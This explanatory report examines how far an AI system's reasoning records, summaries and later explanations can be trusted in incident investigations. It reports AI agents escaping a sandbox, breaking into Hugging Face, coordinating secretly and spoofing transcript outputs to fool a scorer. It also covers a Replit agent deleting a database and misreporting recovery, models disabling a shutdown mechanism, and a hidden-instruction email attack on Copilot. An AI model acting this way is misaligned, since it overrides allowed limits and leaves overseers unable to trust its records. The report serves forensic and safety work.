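# How much weight a model's reasoning record deserves when investigating an AI incident

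## What reasoning records are and what an investigator asks of them

A reasoning record is text that sets out, or appears to set out, how an AI system came to act as it did. Many current language models write out their working before they answer a question or issue a command, and this working is often among the first things investigators read after an AI incident. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's action caused, or could have caused, harm or unauthorised access. The OECD definition quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is narrower, covering only actual harm and calling a near miss a hazard.

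Two investigations in 2026 relied heavily on such records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how AI agents being tested at OpenAI spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other investigation, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In September, Anthropic withdrew an explanation from July that it had based on the models' own stated beliefs.

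### From prompt to action

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Each new token is added to the text the model uses to generate the next. Developers train a reasoning model to take advantage of this by writing intermediate steps before it commits to an answer, so that those steps can influence the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives a simple example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

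An agent is a model of this kind with tools attached. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, passes text to the model and passes the model's commands to the tools. Suppose someone tells an agent to free up space on a server. The scaffolding sends the model that request along with the developer's standing instructions. The model writes some reasoning, perhaps that it should look for the largest folders, and then a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the output to the text. The model reads the output, writes more reasoning and issues another command, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. No human has to take part. In the runs that Anthropic assessed, reasoning and tool calls alternated without any human turn for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

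The transcript is the ordered record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Activations are the numbers inside the model as it processes each token. They carry the computation itself, but people can't simply read them as prose.

### Four texts that go by one name

People use "the model's reasoning" to mean at least four different texts. One is the raw chain of thought, the full working text that the model generates before it acts or answers. It is the only one of the four that was in the model's context when it acted, so only it could have influenced the action.

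A reasoning summary is a shorter account of the raw chain of thought. A second model usually writes it, and the provider shows it to users in place of the original. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop hedging and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They rank what an observer can see by its distance from the computation, from activations to the raw text to processed versions of that text. They note that each step further from the computation can lose information or add distortion.

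An after-the-fact explanation is what a model writes when someone later asks why it acted. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. When its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, questioned it, the agent said that it had run unauthorised commands, that it had panicked at empty query results, and that a rollback would not recover the data (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but the agent was wrong about the rollback. Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked (quoted in LatestLY), and The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Panic was the only reason the agent gave for acting, and nothing outside its own words could confirm or refute it.

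Such an explanation is new text written in reply to a new prompt, and the wording of that prompt can change the answer. Anthropic cut off its incident transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question and let the model reply. The model often answered differently when asked what was going on than when asked specifically whether it had reached the real internet.

The remaining text comes from the investigators. Wijk, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on the Hugging Face investigation with two colleagues. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. The team therefore relied on analysis agents, AI systems that read and condense transcripts, to look for patterns and pick out passages for people to check. These agents, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages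 and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out deliberate distortion either, because the same model had taken part in the attack. A remark about motive in these summaries may therefore be an analysis agent's charitable reading of another agent's account of itself.

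### What it did, what it considered, what caused it

An investigator may read any of these texts to learn what the model did, what it considered, or what caused the action. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation listed the sequence of key actions and the agents' reasoning as separate questions, and left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR's wider list of questions for such investigations, which The Decoder reported, also treats root causes separately. Its questions about root causes include whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

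Tool calls and their outputs are the best evidence of what the model did. If the agent on the server writes that it will delete a folder, that establishes a plan, but the delete command and the server's response establish that the deletion happened, as long as nobody, including the agent, has altered the log.

The raw chain of thought is most useful for showing what the model considered. If it contains a remark that the folder might hold the only backups, then the model generated that consideration, and the remark was part of the text from which it went on to generate the delete command. Anthropic cautions that models do not always put into words everything that affects their behaviour, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the backups is only weak evidence that the risk to them had no effect. A summary that doesn't mention them is even weaker evidence, because its writer may have left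 the remark out.

Cause is harder to establish, because a causal claim concerns what would have happened under different conditions. The text of a single run does not show whether the agent would still have deleted the folder if the request had been less urgent or the folder had had another name. Many of the causes may also be invisible to the model, such as a filter that its developer forgot to install. Ezell and colleagues describe incidents as a chain in which system factors, such as training data and scaffolding, and contextual factors, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions, lead to errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They still want investigators to have the recorded reasoning, since it can expose false assumptions or an explicit bad plan, but they note that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

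Anthropic states that reading the chain of thought and asking follow-up questions both rely on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. The company still trusts these two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a fair reason to expect fewer misreadings, but it does not make the text a more accurate report of what caused the model's actions.

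Investigators still have to ask why the model acted as it did, because the remedy depends on the answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", describes a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, and was perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will work around the filter. The essay calls the harm a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing it, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead.

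A worrying action alone seldom shows whether the model had a bad motive or was confused. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the possibility of confusion. The essay collects ten such cases. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who studied the case, traced the behaviour to uncertainty over which of two instructions took priority, and it disappeared once the prompt made the priority clear. In work like this, investigators use the chain of thought to find possible explanations, which they then test with experiments.

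The essay uses "motivation" to mean a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. It acknowledges that a model may have no coherent, human-like motives, and that one part of the network may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches the factors that caused the action. In the triangle example, Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the prompt, that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, so that its working looks like addition even though it copied the number.

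Researchers define faithfulness slightly differently. Li and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful when the model's activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning to be procedurally correct. That requirement suits a doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis, but it is awkward for an incident investigator, who needs to separate errors of reasoning from errors of reporting. If an agent misreads a folder's name, writes down the misreading and acts on it, its record is an accurate account of a bad inference, which is what the investigator hopes to find.

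Nobody can compare a model's computation with its written reasoning line by line, so researchers usually measure faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a test in which a predictor sees a model's answer and chain of thought for one input, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly different input. Reasoning that improves the guess counts as more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different faithfulness measures gave divergent results on the same data. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it, and measured rates also vary from model to model.

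Reasoning is plausible if it convinces its reader, and it can do that while being wrong about the world, the model, or both. One of the models that Li and colleagues studied wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory, creating a security hole. A jury of three language models, which had the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough memory.

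Monitorability is whether reading the text helps someone predict or detect a behaviour. Li and colleagues define it relative to a monitor, the person or system reading the text, who must beat a simple baseline on new cases. A weak monitor can therefore fail even when the record is good. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two things a human monitor needs: whether the text is legible and whether it covers all the reasoning the answer required. It explicitly excludes faithfulness, which it treats as a separate matter.

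Two experiments by Li and colleagues show that a good score on one property cannot stand in for a good score on the other, though neither result is strong. In the security study, they suppressed a pattern in one model's activations that went with the step of identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the stated step reflected computation that mattered, though the difference is statistically borderline. Yet the jury agreed with the human reviewers on only 42% of that model's analyses, whereas marking every analysis correct would have matched the reviewers on 53%. In the other study, the researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, but a rule that used only the final answer did as well, and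 seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed.

The distinction matters more after an incident than before one, because a monitor looks for a behaviour that somebody has already named, whereas an investigator may not yet know what to look for. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigators need readable reasoning to work out which questions to ask, so a chain of thought would fall short even if it let a reader answer every yes-or-no question correctly.

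### Evidential weight

How far a record should move an investigator depends on a comparison. Take a hypothesis H, say that the agent deleted the folder because it mistook the backups for rubbish, and a piece of evidence E, say a line of working that calls the folder unused. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

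likelihood ratio = P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)

Bayes's theorem then gives the rule for changing one's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

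Suppose the last biscuits are gone, and a parent thinks it as likely as not that their daughter took them, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The daughter has crumbs on her sleeve. The chance of crumbs is perhaps 60% if she took the biscuits and 10% if she did not, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and the probability of guilt rises to about 86%. Then she denies it. A guilty child would deny it 90% of the time and an innocent child always would, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. The odds fall from 6 to 1 to 5.4 to 1, and the probability of guilt falls to about 84%. The denial is nearly worthless as evidence because the parent was likely to hear it whether or not the daughter took the biscuits.

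A model's stated reason can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. Suppose an agent deletes a folder after writing that the folder is unused. To judge whether that reason caused the deletion, an investigator needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agent writing that line if the reason was the cause, divided by the probability if something else was. If the agent would have written the line either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the line is little help in finding the cause. The same line in an intact raw chain of thought is still close to conclusive evidence that the agent produced that consideration before it acted. The denominator is hard to estimate because it depends on how often this model writes such a line when something else is the cause, which a single transcript can't show.

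Prior odds also matter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that reasonable observers will start out sceptical that a model meant harm, because so many alarming cases have turned out to have mundane explanations. If an observer starts with odds of 1 to 99, evidence that is twenty times as likely under misalignment as under a mistake raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to about 17%.

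## Establishing which record exists and whether it is intact

An investigator should start identifying and checking reasoning records within days of the incident, because providers delete logs on a schedule. For each record, the investigator should note what kind of text it is, who holds copies, when each holder will delete their copy, what anyone has cut or rewritten, and whether the model could have altered it.

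The company that deployed an agent may have only the tool calls and a reasoning summary, while the provider has the raw chain of thought. In long runs, software also replaces the earlier part of the text with a shorter version so that the model can continue, a process called compaction. Investigators then need the full text to establish what happened and the shortened version to establish what the model still had in its context when it acted.

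### What to ask for before it disappears

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues listed what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. The most important item is an activity log, a complete record of the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as the filters that check its answers. It covers the developer's instructions, the user's prompts, web pages and other outside material, the reasoning, the actions, and metadata such as timestamps and session identifiers. Investigators need different parts of the log to test different explanations. If a hidden instruction on a web page may have caused the error, they need the page, and if a filter may have failed, they need the filter's log. The reasoning is relevant to nearly every explanation, though it may contain sensitive material.

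Ezell and colleagues also ask for records of each tool, including its state before, during and after the agent used it. Some of this never reaches the transcript. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of page snapshots, which won't show whether somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

The EchoLeak flaw shows how little outsiders can conclude without such records. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They wanted to see the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, but the advisories included none of these.

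How long these records survive depends on the provider and the contract. As of August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing by default. Providers revise these terms, so an investigator should check which ones applied on the day of the incident. Under a 30-day rule, the provider may already have deleted its copy if the investigator first hears of the incident five weeks later. Under zero retention, there may never have been a copy. The investigator should therefore ask the provider to suspend deletion in the first message.

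Ezell and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement for everyone, in which the developer keeps complete logs for a default period and extends it if an investigation needs them. They suggest a longer default for cases such as agents that handle money or have access to a user's accounts. They would also restrict who can get zero retention. Published incident reports could include redacted logs, and investigators could get the complete ones on request.

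To test an explanation by running the model again, investigators need the logs, the exact model version, the scaffolding, and settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access to the model itself, on the developer's premises if necessary.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left a huge number of records, and Wijk and colleagues spent much of their investigation finding out how complete the records were. Two of the three investigators were from METR, and the third, Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

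The attack grew out of an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, the flag, as proof. Some tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered that they could leave one another messages on a shared server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

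The agents also had a reason to falsify their records. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI ran no such scorer. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

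### What the investigators received

OpenAI chose the period for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for AI analysis. They acknowledge that not wanting to deter other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

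The evidence was mainly the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included raw chains of thought, and a dump of the message board, from which the team recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. The team received it over three visits. On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can show how the attack worked, but it's a poor guide to how common any behaviour or motive was among the agents.

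On the second visit, the team checked how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set of transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity. It then invited the team back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a plain text search for the board's location on the server. The team already had some of these. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent in the set.

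Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The sample supports that if the six less exact matches are right. If the set had lacked the agents that wrote 5% of messages, there would have been only about a 4% chance of finding one or none of their messages in a sample of 100.

The method starts from the board, though, so it can't detect messages that agents passed by other routes. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package server. Some agents also exchanged files on outside services, which Wijk and colleagues believe accounted for a small minority of the traffic.

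The investigators never had access to the model that ran about 95% of the agents. It was an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a sensible way to contain it, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the model from a chosen point in a transcript to see whether it would act the same way. Their account of why those agents acted as they did is therefore based on reading what the agents wrote.

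People who read only the published findings have less evidence. The team's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 verbatim passages in the public version. Many others appear as paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around the parts the investigators were unsure they had understood. The investigators left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have given a false sense of precision. A paraphrase can still show that an agent considered an objection, but a reader shouldn't draw conclusions from its exact wording or from how hesitant it sounds.

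### Gaps and false entries

Most of the transcripts are missing a small amount of activity. Some stop early. In others, the agent's container (the isolated environment in which its commands ran) was reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it but left its messages on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had lost part of its run this way, and in its later reasoning it remarked on finding messages it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. Allowing for transcripts that stop early as well, they believe they have records of a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

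The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The order of events within one transcript is clear without them, but comparing two transcripts, or a transcript and a server log, requires a common clock. The team built one from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a server's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so this test is weak evidence of accuracy where they are sparse. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the team's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

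False entries are a more serious problem than gaps. Spoofing makes a transcript show a command or a result that differs from what happened. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests of the technique and easy to spot. The 7% is a minimum, because an earlier search for deception had missed the spoofing and the later one overlooked several cases. They also looked for subtler or larger falsification and found none. They argue that if agents had done this, the search should also have found some cases of middling severity. The argument is fair, but it relies on AI classifiers that had already missed simpler cases.

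The chain of thought helped expose the spoofing, because agents wrote openly about their attempts and celebrated when they worked. A search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. Tool outputs are normally better evidence than reasoning of what an agent did, but in this incident the agents had tampered with some of the outputs and, as far as anyone has found, none of the reasoning. Investigators should therefore judge each part of a transcript separately.

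OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, and it is worth asking OpenAI whether they do.

Agents also edited log files inside their own containers. Wijk and colleagues explain that the transcripts did not come from these files, so the edits did not damage the evidence. The agents realised this, but some tried anyway. It is less certain that the message board is intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator rights over the server that hosted it. The team saw agents try to change or delete messages and never saw one succeed, but it had no transcripts of the agents breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, so it can't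 rule out changes made then.

### Checking the reasoning against independent logs

When a record is in doubt, an investigator should look for a second record that the agent did not write and could not change. The investigator can take a statement in the reasoning, work out what trace would exist elsewhere if it were true, and look for that trace.

For example, the agent that founded the message board later reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously. Other agents' transcripts show that many of them had come across the founder's messages and then worked out how to post their own. (A smaller board elsewhere on the server predated the founder's, but the founder didn't know that.) The founder's reasoning is good evidence of what it believed, but an investigator who relied on it would have been misled about the board's history.

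The most persuasive check came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The company had used its own analysis agents to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It had a detailed record of actions but did not yet know which model had taken them.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and contacted Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its investigation. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned from this exchange that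 it was responsible. The two organisations had found the same credentials and the same account in separate records, which would be very unlikely if they had been investigating different attacks.

More evidence was public. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on over 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. Investigators can examine files like these without relying on OpenAI or Hugging Face to provide them, but the agents chose what to put there. Public files can also disappear, so investigators should make their own copies early. OpenAI, for example, arranged to preserve and then remove the ones on the outside storage platform.

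An agent may still be able to access a log held by another organisation. These agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. No published account reports that they altered its logs, but an investigator should ask how Hugging Face ruled this out.

### Where the published accounts agree and differ

Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, and had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. The two reports give nearly the same times for the main events of the attack. They differ elsewhere, and some of the differences may have innocent explanations. All times are in UTC.

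| Point | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Agent first reads files on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agent first runs its own commands there, 11 July | about 16:00 | 16:07 |
| Working credentials found | two | 14 |
| First message on the main board, 8 July | about 23:00 | 16:01 |
| Data on the package server before its replacement on 6 July | messages erased | storage preserved |
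| Main reason for the attack | learning how the scorer worked | finding solutions to the tasks |

The accounts that agree closely on times are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the companies' timelines, and OpenAI's report drew on Wijk and colleagues' investigation. Hugging Face's figures provide a better check. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on the Italian website noze, gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, about twice as many as on the next busiest day. Traffic on the agents' message board also peaked that day.

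Investigators also need to know what a log's totals include, as the same figures show. Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 July, two days before agents first read files on its servers, and its total for that day covers the agents' escape from their sandbox. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in its timeline failed (Fortune, 2026), so an entry may record only a failed attempt.

The seven-hour difference over the first message may be a matter of definition. Wijk and colleagues write that the founding agent learned to create entries on the server seven hours before it posted its first message, so it would have learned this at about 16:00. OpenAI may have counted one of the agent's early test entries as the start of the board. The difference in the number of credentials is harder to explain, since both accounts describe the credentials as working. The analysis agents that Wijk and colleagues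 relied on could have made a mistake, but that is a guess.

The accounts of the old package server could also both be right. OpenAI switched to a new server, which started out empty, but OpenAI may still have the old server's storage. If so, that storage may contain messages from before 6 July that the outside team never saw. The team received only one transcript from that period, and it shows an agent discovering a message board that was already in use.

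Hugging Face's logs cannot resolve the disagreement over motive. They can show that an agent downloaded a dataset, but not whether it was looking for the answer to its task or for clues about the scorer. For that, investigators have to use the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When asked for one main motive, the analysis agents chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to inspect the labels carefully. Their finding about why the agents attacked Hugging Face therefore depends partly on how well one model summarized what another had written.

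## What is lost or added when a second model writes the summary

Most people outside the company that developed a model can read only summaries of its reasoning. If a summary mentions a plan, the plan was probably in the original. But if a summary leaves something out, that is only weak evidence that the model did not consider it. Summaries are also a poor guide to how sure the model was and which thought came first. Few researchers can compare a provider's summaries with the original reasoning, so it is hard to establish exactly how unreliable they are on these points.

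### What providers let outsiders see

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers that covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, says that customers never receive the raw chain of thought, whatever settings they use. A different model, which Anthropic does not name, writes a summary of it. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for this arrangement and says the summary keeps the key ideas.

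Many customers don't have the summary either. With Anthropic's newer models, the reasoning field comes back empty unless the developer asks for a summary in the request. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. An investigator might mistake this change in detail for a sign that the model became less careful as it worked. Anthropic is also testing a setting that returns the short progress updates some models write between tool calls and leaves out the rest of the reasoning. The same field in a log can therefore hold a summary, a progress update or nothing, so the investigator needs to know which setting the developer used at the time.

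OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* described much the same arrangement in June 2026, when it recommended GPT-5.5. Customers don't see the raw reasoning but can request a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI. Different models have different summarisers, some concise and others detailed, but the guide doesn't identify them or explain why OpenAI withholds the original. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the verbatim passages in the published report on the Hugging Face attack. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) includes Google among the companies that no longer return raw reasoning, and attributes this to a wish to protect intellectual property and limit leaks.

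A customer who asks for a summary may still not get one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained that o3 and o3-pro returned blank summaries. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff called this "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. Agents nearly always have tools, so the gap affects the records an incident investigator needs. The reply added that OpenAI had improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models. With the older models at least, a blank summary does not mean the model acted without reasoning.

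Billing records can show how much text is missing. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response. In one example from its guide, they make up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary, so an investigator can estimate the length of the reasoning by subtracting the rest of the output from the total. A three-sentence summary of 20,000 tokens of reasoning leaves out nearly all of it, even if the summary sounds complete.

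Some outsiders get the raw text by arrangement, as METR has from OpenAI. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning and that customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 models should contact their account team. An investigator should therefore ask for the raw text from both the company that developed the model and the company that sold access to it.

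Some customers also hold an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can't read. Anthropic returns one with each block of reasoning, even when it omits the summary, and the customer's software sends it back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's guide describes a similar option for customers whose data it doesn't store. If the deployer saved these encrypted copies, they may be available even if the provider has deleted its logs or never kept any. An investigator should preserve them unaltered, keep them confidential and ask the provider to decrypt them, though neither company's guide promises that service.

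Asking the model to repeat its reasoning is no substitute for the original record. Several Claude models may refuse, and any answer would be an after-the-fact explanation.

### Missing steps and missing doubt

Anthropic designed its summaries to add little delay, so customers can receive them as a stream. The summariser, which has to leave out a lot, therefore chooses what to keep before anyone knows there has been an incident, and probably before it has received the end of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found that the full reasoning was more detailed than the displayed summaries.

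The examples come from a mathematics competition, where it's easy to see what a summary leaves out. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find a probability for twelve letters paired off at random. It worked through the cases, counted 1,920 favourable pairings out of 10,395, reduced the fraction to 128/693 and finished with a few notes on how to present the answer. The displayed summary covered only those notes and contained no mathematics. Someone who relied on it would think the model had spent its effort on being clear to the user.

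An incident summary with the same fault could seriously mislead. If the agent that deleted the server folder had ended its reasoning by planning its report to the user, a summary might cover only that plan and leave out the agent's earlier remark about the backups.

A summary can also leave out the doubt attached to a thought. On a geometry problem, Claude Opus 4.8 began with an answer it seemed to remember, writing 225√3/2 with a question mark. It then dropped that answer and calculated the area as 507√3. The summary included the abandoned figure as a plain statement in the middle of the working and the calculated one two sentences later. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a reader who had only the summary couldn't tell that one figure was a discarded guess. A summariser that writes before it has seen the next step would be prone to this kind of mistake, though nobody has shown that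 this was the cause here.

A summary that turns a question into a statement can change an investigation's finding. If "Is this the only backup?" becomes "This is the only backup", the agent seems to have known what it was about to destroy, when the original suggests that it didn't know and should have checked. Lost doubt can also work in the agent's favour. If "this is probably a test system" becomes "this is a test system", the agent seems to have made an honest mistake, when it had seen a risk and gone ahead.

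### Changes of order and additions

The order of thoughts matters because people tend to read reasoning as a path to a decision. If an agent decides to delete a folder and then looks for a justification, a summary that puts the justification first makes it look like the reason for the deletion.

Wholesale reordering may be fairly uncommon. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by five leading models with summaries by people and found that the models' summaries kept closer to the order of the source. But the sources were documents such as scientific and legal texts, and the order of reasoning that doubles back on itself may be harder to follow.

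Even when a summary keeps the steps in order, it can lose the connection between two of them. On another geometry problem, Claude Opus 4.8 opened with the answer, 293, and then wrote "Let me verify by computing". The summary also opened with the answer, but it introduced the calculation with "Let me set up coordinates". Nothing else of importance was missing, but the omitted phrase was the only sign that the model was checking an answer it already had. Without it, a reader could easily take the calculation for the source of the answer.

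Li and colleagues warn that a summary may add unsupported claims as well as leave things out, although they did not test any summaries. Added tone is probably easier to miss than added facts. In the problem about letters, the summary described the user's request for a step-by-step answer as "a great way to clarify things". The reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues print has only clipped notes such as "Need step by step". They abridged the text, so the enthusiasm could have been in a part they left out, but the summariser seems to have added it.

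OpenAI's guide has a similar example. Someone asks for the capital of France, and the summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single plain sentence. The model may have considered a more colourful answer and dropped it, or the summariser may have introduced the idea, and a customer can't find out which.

Both summaries are in the first person, which encourages readers to take the wording as the agent's own. This is especially risky when investigating motive, because eagerness, reluctance or regret in a summary could come entirely from the summarizing model. A finding about the agent's attitude therefore needs the raw text.

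### Softened and reversed content

A model's reasoning during an incident often contains material that developers train models to avoid, such as plans to steal credentials or deceive a user. A summariser might tone this down without any sign that it had. There is good evidence that models do this to other kinds of text.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested it with 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the central claim, which the model would agree with in one and disagree with in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarise the documents, and a separate model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A clearly separate disclaimer was acceptable. Their main measure was a simple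 difference:

faithfulness gap = faithful share for agreeable claims − faithful share for disagreeable claims

Every model summarized documents faithfully less often when it did not agree with the claim, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with about 99% of its summaries faithful when it agreed and 66.7% when it did not. The documents were otherwise the same, so poor reading can't explain the difference. On political and moral questions, where the models had no confident view, nearly all the summaries were faithful.

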